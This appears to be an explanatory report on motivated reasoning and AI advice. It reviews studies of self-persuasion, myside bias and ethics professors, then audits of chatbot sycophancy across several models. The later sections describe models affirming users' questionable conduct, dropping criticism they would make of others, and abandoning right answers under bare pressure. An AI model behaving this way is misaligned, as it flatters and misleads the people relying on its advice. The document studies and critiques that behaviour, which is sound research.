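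In the original experiment, allocators who could take eight tokens were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the bribe. In the replication the difference was 22.5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The original allocators also thought worse of partners in general, but that effect fell from 15 points to a negligible 3 in the replication. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that people may distort only the belief they need, since an allocator can justify taking one partner's tokens without thinking badly of everyone else. They had also made the instructions clearer about what partners knew, which could explain why their results differed from the original. Another team that used the original wording found both effects.

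### Debaters who came to believe their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele went to four international debating competitions because laboratory students may have little practice at arguing and little reason to get the answer right. At the competitions, 473 debaters from 58 countries argued about 19 topics. The organisers assigned each team a side at random. Teams then had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up.

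The researchers measured debaters' beliefs just before and just after each debate. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic. They could win money for accurate answers to the first two questions, and the researchers actually made the donations.

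| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that helped one side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that one side would win in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

(The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions, where the gap beforehand was 6.9 points.)

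After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already believed more of the facts that suited them. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, so they probably believed the answers they gave. Experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts but no less confident in their position. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again at the end of the preliminary rounds of the online competitions, the bias was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

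These effects average 0.18 standard deviations across the three measures, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues think that publication bias could explain part of the difference, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people persuade themselves easily. Of these experiments, theirs is probably the best guide to self-persuasion outside the laboratory, because it was large and preregistered and the debaters were doing something they would have done anyway.

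The donations barely changed. The gap between the two sides was not statistically significant before the debate, and it was a fifth of one step afterwards. Arguing for a position seems to have affected people's beliefs more than their donations, but the donation question was also the most complicated, and some debaters may have rushed it.

### Asking for arguments on one side only

The debating study helps explain why one-sided preparation is risky. Debaters persuaded themselves partly because they put more work into arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this when they judged the case. At the online competitions, only 57% of the arguments debaters could think of before the debate favoured their side. But if the man asks an assistant for reasons not to repay the £300, all the arguments in the reply may favour him. To judge them fairly, he would have to remember that he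 asked for only one side.

Asking for the opposing arguments later might not be enough. The debaters listened to their opponents for much of an hour, and the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5, but the gap in beliefs hardly changed. This may be because they were still trying to win. On political questions, where debaters often had to argue against their own views, disagreement between left and right shrank during the debates. So opposing arguments can change people's views, but perhaps not while they are still defending a position.

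Debaters also had to invent their arguments and deliver them in public, while someone who consults a chatbot can read its reasons sceptically and reject them, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have done. The comparison fits better when the user is trying to persuade someone. If the man asks for help writing a message to his friend explaining why he won't be paying, he has to choose the best arguments and make them convincing, and he might well convince himself in the process. Nobody has shown whether this happens less when the AI does most of the writing.

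An agreeable assistant could also help someone keep a convenient belief. Spiekermann notes in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it. A chatbot isn't a peer, but it may reassure someone in the same way by accepting their version of events. They could also blame its advice if a friend complains.

The same assistant could argue the friend's side just as well, but it matters a great deal whether the user has to ask for it. An assistant that presents the other side only on request works rather like the button in the hidden-payoff game. The people who pressed that button were already more generous than average. Many of those who didn't press it would have acted generously if someone had told them the consequences, and users like them are the least likely to ask for a second opinion.

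## Are better reasoners more ethical or less biased?

An AI assistant can help people find and test arguments. Some people are already good at this, so their behaviour gives a rough idea of what to expect. If they judged their own side more fairly or treated others better, help with reasoning might do the same for everyone else. Researchers have looked for such differences among intelligent people, people who are good with numbers and professors of ethics, and have mostly found none. Teaching people about one particular moral question has had more effect.

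### Arguments for and against one's own view

In work first published in 1985, the psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues asked people to think through public controversies and write down everything that came to mind. The participants ranged from first-year high school students to fourth-year graduate students, and some had left education years earlier. The researchers counted the separate lines of argument each person gave for their own side and for the other side. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports that each year of education added only about a tenth of an argument, and that those who had left education did about as well as students with similar schooling.

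Intelligence made more difference, mostly to the number of arguments people gave for their own side. Among 99 university students, scores on a short vocabulary-based intelligence test correlated 0.37 with the number of arguments for their own side and −0.08 with the number for the other side. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) A study of 20 high school students found the same pattern, but another high school sample showed no clear relationship with either number. Perkins, Farady and Bushey also reported the pattern in 1991. Perkins concluded that intelligent people tend to use their ability to strengthen their own case instead of exploring the whole issue.

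Perkins also tested students before and after several kinds of teaching:

| Teaching | Arguments for own side, before and after | Arguments for other side, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| High school debate class, two semesters | 2.7 → 3.7 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| College programme stressing critical thinking, two semesters | 2.4 → 3.0 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Graduate course on educational design, one semester | 3.0 → 3.0 | 1.1 → 1.6 |
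| First year of law school | 4.1 → 4.2 | 0.9 → 1.2 |
| Short course on reasoning, four weeks | 2.6 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 2.3 |

The debate teachers stressed attention to both sides, but their students only got better at arguing for their own. Only the short course produced a statistically significant gain in arguments for the other side. In its 16 lessons, high school students practised, among other things, finding reasons against their own position. Just 37 students took it, and some of their gain could have come from repeating the test. Still, the comparison suggests that people don't learn to consider the other side just by becoming better at arguing.

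These were political questions, and people may think differently about their own lives. In another experiment, Perkins recruited 39 adults who were facing a major decision, such as one about a job, their health or a marriage. On average, they gave 4.7 arguments for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it, compared with 2.5 and 1.4 on a question about nuclear weapons. But Perkins had deliberately chosen people who were finding their decision difficult. If the man is already torn about the £300, he can probably list his friend's reasons without much help. He is more likely to overlook them if he has never thought of the money as an open question, and then he might not consult anyone.

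Psychologists call this one-sidedness myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in ways that favour the opinions one already holds. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, review studies using several methods and conclude that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one set of studies, smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The researchers found biases of this kind on 15 issues, and the more intelligent participants were no less biased on any of them.

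In one of their experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash, and 78.4% said the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record and that Germany was considering a ban. Of these students, 51.4% supported the ban. The gap was the same for students above and below the median in intelligence. Some of it could reflect familiarity, since students who had ridden safely in an Explorer might reasonably have doubted the figure.

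Nearly all of these participants were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population does, so the studies could have missed a modest relationship. The relationship does appear when researchers tell people to set their beliefs aside. For instance, participants might judge whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows logically from two premises, one of which is that everything people smoke is healthy. It does follow, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this. They can apparently ignore an opinion when asked to, but are no more likely than others to realise that they should, so an AI assistant could remind them.

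### The skin cream and the gun ban

These studies suggest that ability doesn't reduce bias. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported that ability even seemed to increase bias on political questions. They measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with a nine-question test. They then gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed.

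Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. Here is one version, with the numbers that Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reused in a later replication:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Most people think the cream works, because far more of its users got better than got worse, and because 223 is more than 107. But many more patients used the cream than didn't. The proper comparison is between the share of each group that improved:

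- with the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75%
- without it, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84%

Patients who used the cream were therefore less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both obvious shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59% of all participants answered incorrectly.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed how many cities had more crime and how many had less. The researchers swapped the column headings for some of them, so each person saw a table whose correct answer was either that the ban reduced crime, which liberals tend to believe, or that it increased crime, which conservatives tend to believe.

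Numerate people did better with the skin cream, whatever their politics. On the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant. The researchers' statistical model compared people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three:

| Participant and correct answer | Advantage of the more numerate |
|---|---|
| Liberal, ban reduced crime | 32 points |
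| Liberal, ban increased crime | 11 points |
| Conservative, ban increased crime | 21 points |
| Conservative, ban reduced crime | 3 points |

Neither of the two smaller advantages was clearly different from zero. Among less numerate people, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to get it right than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

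Kahan and colleagues think people protect beliefs that mark them as loyal members of their group, since being wrong about gun policy does an individual almost no harm but an unpopular opinion can lose them friends. Suppose the table seems at first glance to show that the ban failed. A conservative who is good with numbers likes that answer and stops there. An equally numerate liberal dislikes it, works out the percentages and finds that the ban succeeded. A less numerate liberal would also like to reach that conclusion but doesn't know how.

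By this account, numerate people were at least as accurate as others in all four cases, and the political gap widened because they gave many more correct answers when the truth suited their politics. An AI assistant could work out the percentages for anyone. If it always did so, nobody could stop at a convenient first impression. But if people asked for help only when they disliked the obvious answer, the assistant would give less numerate people the same selective advantage.

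### Attempts to repeat the result

The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way. Using a similar design, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people read data in ways that suited their politics, but did not find that numeracy made this worse. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters argued that a proper test needed a large sample of typical Americans.

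*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) then repeated the study with 3,000 people. According to Yu and Opfer, the team did not find that numeracy generally strengthened the effect of political ideology. Other researchers have classed the results as mixed, but three members of the team later wrote in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* that they had failed to find the original pattern.

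Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed the complaint about samples in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative US panel, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as in the original study.

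People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped about equally in both cases, with the same increase in numeracy raising the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while more numerate people were only 2 points more accurate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that numeracy reduces bias. Only the tax question showed anything like the original pattern, and that result wasn't significant either.

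Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Their own study is probably the best single test, because it was preregistered, was more than twice the size of the original and covered five topics. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at telling two conflicting sets of results apart, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy affected their bias towards their own views.

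Together, these studies support the idea that people read data partly according to their politics, but not that cleverer people do this more. That is mildly reassuring about AI, since the fear that more reasoning power automatically means better rationalizing relied heavily on the original result. But in the replication by Stagnaro and colleagues, the bias was about the same size at every level of numeracy, so greater numeracy didn't reliably protect people from it.

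Making the problem easier seems to help. Yu and Opfer showed some of their 1,000 participants the proportions as shaded lines instead of a table of numbers, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56%. The improvement was similar for political and non-political questions, so the lines probably helped people understand the data without removing any particular bias. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found in a conference study, *Motivated Numeracy*, that people's first conclusions matched their ideology but that this bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version of the problem.

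### Why able people can disagree without being biased

Even if able people were more politically divided than others, this wouldn't show that they reason badly. Two people can weigh evidence in the same way and still reach very different conclusions because they started with different beliefs or saw different evidence.

Suppose four people start with no opinion about whether a gun ban reduces crime. Two read a newspaper that prints only reports that the ban works, and the other two read one that prints only reports that it backfires. Each report is twice as likely to appear if its conclusion is true, so someone who understands one report should double the odds they give that conclusion. In each pair, one reader is good with statistics and understands four reports, while the other understands only one.

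| Reports understood | Probability that the ban works, first newspaper | Probability that the ban works, second newspaper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 88 points |

The better readers disagree much more, although none of the four wanted either conclusion to be true. They failed to allow for their newspaper selecting its reports, which is an ordinary mistake that doesn't require a motive. Surveys often show a similar pattern. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020), for example, found that people with different cultural values disagreed more about immigration if they knew more about numbers, economics and science. The researchers say this fits motivated reasoning, but they didn't test the cause.

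Prior beliefs could also explain why people check some answers more carefully than others. A shopper who expects to pay £40 will check a £400 bill line by line, but will probably accept one for £42. Someone who has read a lot of good evidence that gun bans reduce crime might look twice at a table that seems to show otherwise. If they are good with numbers, they will then notice that they misread it the first time. This would produce the results Kahan and colleagues found even if no one were defending their identity.

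To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure beliefs and political identity independently. Stagnaro and colleagues did this and found that both mattered. People were 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs, and 6 points more accurate when it matched what they already believed. A single question about beliefs is a rough measure, so some of the effect of identity could come from beliefs the question missed.

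Yu and Opfer found no sign that numeracy strengthened the effect of political identity. In an unplanned analysis, however, numeracy helped people more when the correct answer matched their earlier opinion. This happened with the skin cream as well as the gun ban. Since hardly anyone has a political stake in skin cream, the pattern looks more like trust in one's existing beliefs than defence of a group. But the finding needs repeating, because participants were right only about half the time overall, no better than guessing.

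The same caution applies to moral disagreements. Two thoughtful people might disagree about the £300 because one grew up in a family that kept exact accounts and the other in a family that quietly forgot small loans. If each becomes more certain after asking an assistant for help, they may simply have worked out what their different starting points imply.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

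Numeracy is only distantly related to moral reasoning. Professors of ethics are a closer comparison because they spend their careers examining moral arguments. If this practice improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues.

Schwitzgebel and Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, and eating meat. For some of these, they also checked actual behaviour, for instance by looking up voting records and sending emails that seemed to come from students to see who would reply.

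Ethics professors held stricter views on some questions, but on none of the eight did they behave clearly better than both other groups. The contrast was sharpest for meat:

| | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other departments | 19% | 45% |

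Ethics professors were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat, but the differences in what people had eaten were small enough to be due to chance. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. If so, an ethics professor could discover through careful argument that everyone ought to do more, and still behave as colleagues do. The reasoning would be sincere and would change the professor's judgment, but it would have little effect on conduct.

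Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the great majority of issues. This time they didn't consistently hold stricter views either, and on some questions they were more lenient. Vegetarianism was the exception. Ethicists disapproved of eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it. Much of the evidence in both studies is self-reported, and ethicists may be more willing than others to admit their failings, or more anxious to hide them.

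These comparisons can't show how the same professors would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. Some people might take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and studying it might bring them up to the average. Others might take it up because they enjoy clever arguments. Still, a large general benefit seems unlikely, because it would be a coincidence if such differences exactly cancelled it on so many issues, in both the United States and German-speaking countries. The comparisons could easily have missed a smaller benefit, or one limited to issues where the conclusion is unusually clear.

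### What students bought after a class on meat

A classroom experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what students study. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) did this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Singer is a well-known critic of meat-eating. Some students read an article about the ethics of eating meat, and others read one about giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic, and everyone attended a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

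The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals.

| Class topic | Purchases with meat before | Purchases with meat after | Later agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | 52% | 45% | 43% |
| Giving to charity | 52% | 52% | 29% |

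After the class on meat, students chose a meatless meal about one in seven times when they would otherwise have bought one with meat. Unlike most studies of moral reasoning, this one measured everyday behaviour that students had no particular reason to connect with the research. However, students might have compensated by eating more meat elsewhere, and the receipts cover only part of one academic term.

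In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers had 730 students read and discuss a philosophical argument for vegetarianism, and showed half of them a video with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% afterwards, with no detectable difference between those who saw the video and those who didn't. Meat also fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases, though the decline may have been greater among students who saw the video. Meat purchases stayed constant among 226 students who did not receive the instruction. But the researchers didn't randomly assign students to receive the instruction, so those who received it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

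Two differences could explain why one class changed students' behaviour when a career in ethics apparently doesn't change professors'. The class dealt with a single choice that students would face again within hours, whereas the surveys covered eight areas of life, most of which the professors may never have studied. Many students were also new to the argument, while a professor who has known it for twenty years and still eats meat has probably become comfortable doing so.

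The help the students got also favored a particular conclusion. They read an argument for it, discussed the argument with their classmates and knew that an instructor had chosen it. The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of persuasion, new facts about farms and a wish to fit in. Purchase records also can't show whether the students became more ethical, because that depends on whether eating meat is wrong.

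### From skill to assistance

Studies of skilled reasoners are an imperfect guide to AI, because using an assistant differs from having the skill oneself. Someone who is good with numbers can check a calculation, but someone who gets the answer from a chatbot has to decide whether to trust it. The assistant also has no friendship or money at stake in the user's decision, so it could treat both sides more fairly than an equally clever person in the user's position, unless it simply adopts the user's view. Intelligent people's failure to consider the other side therefore means that a more capable assistant won't necessarily be fairer, but not that an assistant must fail too.

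Classroom trials give researchers a better design to copy. They could randomly assign people to discuss either a moral question or an unrelated one with an AI, then observe a related decision weeks later instead of relying on self-reports. To separate persuasion from reasoning, which the meat studies couldn't do, they could also compare an assistant that argues for one conclusion with one that only asks questions.

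Even then, people who use an assistant in daily life choose their own topics. The students had to think about factory farming because it was on the syllabus, but the man doesn't have to bring up the £300.

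## What AI assistants say when users describe their own conduct

If the man does mention the £300, the reply will depend on which assistant he uses and how he tells the story. Researchers audit assistants by sending several models the same descriptions of people's conduct and classifying the replies. Most audits find that models side with the user more than outside judges do, and often leave out criticism they would make if the story were about someone else. But the size of the effect depends a lot on how researchers measure it, and the best-known figure is easy to misread.

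### The audit of 11 models

Cheng and colleagues call this tendency social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters them by contradicting them.

The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of text:

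- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer written by a person
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where the top comment said the writer was in the wrong
- 6,560 statements from people who mentioned doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature or lying about when they had sent some documents

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, they used GPT-4o to sort the replies into four groups: explicit approval, explicit non-approval, implicit approval and neutral. They then calculated an action endorsement rate, which is

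explicit approvals ÷ (explicit approvals + explicit non-approvals).

The analysis left out the implicit and neutral replies because people couldn't sort them reliably. Two human checkers agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate explicit approval from non-approval, but on 49% when they used all four groups.

The models could give only a verdict on the Reddit conflicts, and on average they cleared the writer in 51% of cases. In one post, the writer had left their rubbish bags on a tree branch in a park because they couldn't find a bin. The top commenter said that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

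The 51% is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the top comment blamed the writer. The human approval rate is therefore 0% by design, and a model that answered at random would score about 50%. To distinguish bias towards the user from bad judgment, we would also need to know how often the same models blame writers whom Reddit cleared.

On the harmful actions, the models endorsed the action in an average of 47% of their clear verdicts, ranging from 22% for a model from Qwen to 71% for one from DeepSeek. However, they gave no clear verdict on most of the statements. By the counts that Cheng and colleagues published in an earlier version of the article, only about 10% of all replies explicitly approved of the action. The statements are single sentences without context, and some are fairly mild or already express regret. Still, two assistants checked a sample,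 and one thought that 85% of the sentences mentioned something it would be harmful to affirm, while the other thought 97% did.

### What "49% more often" means

The article's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* followed this wording, telling readers that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm their point of view. Both wordings describe a relative difference, but the figures show a difference of 49 percentage points.

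On the advice requests, people approved in 39.1% of their clear verdicts, and the models approved in 87.4% of theirs on average. The gap is about 48 percentage points, though the article gives it as both 48 and 49, and the earlier version as 47 and 50. The models approved 2.2 times as often as people did. The usual reading, that they approved 49% more often in relative terms, understates the result, because it would put their approval rate at about 58%.

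However, both rates ignore the majority of replies, which contained no clear verdict. The picture changes when we count everything:

| Who replied | Explicitly approved | Explicitly did not approve | Implicit approval or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Models explicitly approved about twice as often as people did, and explicitly disapproved about one-sixth as often. Much of the gap in endorsement rates therefore comes from models criticizing less. Two of the smaller models approved about as often as people or slightly less, but still had high endorsement rates because they hardly ever disapproved. An assistant might not tell the man he is right to keep the £300, but it could well help him word a message to his friend without pointing out that he owes her the money.

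### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

Almost all the people in this comparison were Reddit users. Professional advice columnists wrote only 39 of the 3,027 human answers, and most of the others were the most popular Reddit replies. Maier and colleagues' objection that Reddit users tend to be argumentative therefore applies to the advice requests as well as the conflicts. Popular replies may also be harsher than typical ones. One tells a person who has grown close to a younger colleague, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded," which few people would hear from a friend.

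Cheng and colleagues accept that Reddit reflects the norms of a particular group, but report that their findings held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. Reddit's norms are therefore less likely to explain the whole result. However, the paid workers, like the Reddit users, were strangers to the people they judged and had no relationship with them to protect.

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture how people interact in real life, where they are "also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less agreeable assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

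In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues said that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outside opinion. They also said nobody knows whether close friends would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

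This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves the ideal amount of agreement undefined.

 

### Comparing a model with itself

Researchers can avoid the choice of human judges by comparing what a model tells the user with what it says about the same conduct by someone else. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, did this with seven models and 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions, using five different wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as an ordinary message from a user. These are the results for three of the models:

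| Model | Judged the narrator in the wrong | Dropped that criticism when replying to the user | Added criticism when replying to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 27.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.0% |

(The third column is a share of the posts where the model had blamed the narrator, and the last is a share of the others, which for Claude were only 12 posts.)

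In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been unpleasant at college. The juror kept quiet about the connection and pushed the other jurors to convict. A model asked to evaluate the narrator called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the user wrote as the juror, the reply was that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection.

Because both judgments come from the model, an argumentative human baseline can't explain the gap. But only the first request included an instruction to evaluate anyone, so some of the criticism may be missing from the second response because it wasn't clearly requested.

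Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling, which made most of them drop more criticism, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy on the Reddit posts rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often became non-committal instead of openly taking the user's side. Li and colleagues counted only changes in the verdict, so softer wording alone did not count as sycophancy.

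Another test gives a model both sides of the same conflict. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer not at fault, and paired each with a version told by the other person. In one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out without making dinner, and in the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it finds the writer not at fault in both versions.

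This method doesn't require people to judge the model's answers. But those answers could only be that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, so clearing both sides could also reflect a judgment that nobody had behaved badly.

Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and still found sycophancy. These models were newer than those tested by Cheng and colleagues, whose audit ran from March to August 2025 and included models as old as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Klem and Peters also compared the consumer websites with the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. The websites were generally more sycophantic, with an odds ratio of up to 7.56. At that ratio, a model that softened its criticism in 30% of replies through the programming interface would do so in about 76% on the website. DeepSeek was an exception, clearing both sides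 in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface and 43% on the website. An audit of one version is therefore a poor guide to what users of the other will see.

Developers report some improvement in even newer models. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could score well and still fail to mention that the user owes someone money.

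### How the user tells the story

A user who wants approval might add a sentence in his own defence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether this works, using 2,939 Reddit posts and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They made small changes to each post while keeping the underlying conflict the same, and counted how often the verdict changed:

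| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| No change, same model asked again | 8.3% |
| Trivial details added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence added | 10.8% |
| Story told from a different point of view | 24.3% |

Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models 1.9 percentage points more likely to put the blame on the narrator alone. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models switched to blaming him once he said he had done nothing wrong. Admitting that other people disapproved raised blame by 4.3 points. These models therefore don't simply adopt a narrator's self-assessment.

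The form of the question made much more difference. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict from a fixed list, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they sent only the story, this fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict. Free-form advice is difficult to sort into verdicts, and human checkers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, although they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. The drop is very large even allowing for some errors. Most people probably don't give a chatbot a list of verdicts, so audits that require a verdict can make models look more critical than they are in ordinary use.

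Answers to forced choices can also depend on how the options are presented. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", so a percentage from a single wording is only a rough estimate.

Some details should change a verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added good consequences, vivid suffering or a close relationship with the person affected. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break the rule. The 132 people in a small survey shifted by similar amounts (8 to 12 points), so this sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models shifted less than their older ones. But an assistant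 can't check the details it receives, such as whether the man needs the £300 for his daughter's school trip.

The wording of a question can also interact with models' own biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports an exaggerated omission bias in models, a tendency to judge harm caused by doing nothing more leniently than harm caused by acting. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that the same study also found that changing the yes–no framing of a question could reverse a model's decision. Both effects could matter for an unpaid debt. The man can keep the money by doing nothing, and "Should I pay her back?" might get a different answer from "Is it all right to leave it?"

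### When the user pushes back

An assistant that changes its mind when a user objects may be responding to a good point rather than being sycophantic. Kim and Flanigan therefore tested pressure toward both right and wrong answers. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, and added a claim, without supporting reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of them.

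| Type of question | Corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure | Abandoned a right answer under misleading pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, models yielded somewhat more often to helpful pressure than to unhelpful pressure, but on moral questions they yielded to both equally often. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

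A simpler explanation is that the models' original answers matched the answer key only by chance. Before any pressure, they chose the "right" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If so, we should expect them to change right and wrong answers at equal rates. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4o the best known. The experiment does show that a bare appeal to authority or popularity often changes a model's moral answer, but it is weak evidence about whether models recognise good moral arguments.

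Asking the models to reason before answering didn't help. It raised both moral rates to about 51%, while telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered both to about 17%. Kim and Flanigan also examined the explanations models gave after giving in to misleading pressure. On moral questions, the pressure had usually distorted the reasoning and not just the final answer. This looks a lot like human rationalization, although a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

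Principled language in an AI's reply is not a reliable sign of sound advice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified more than 600 replies from 13 models using a psychological scale of moral reasoning. About 86% appealed to abstract principles such as human dignity or universal rights, compared with about 20% of typical human answers. The models did this largely regardless of the dilemma, and some chose actions that didn't fit the principles they had cited. A user could therefore get an equally high-minded reply in support of either choice.

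### What happens in real conversations

Audits use selected stories, so they can't show how often real users hear unwarranted approval. Surveys show that asking AI for advice is common. *Singles in America* found that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, but given the survey's focus on singles, that figure may not describe people in relationships.

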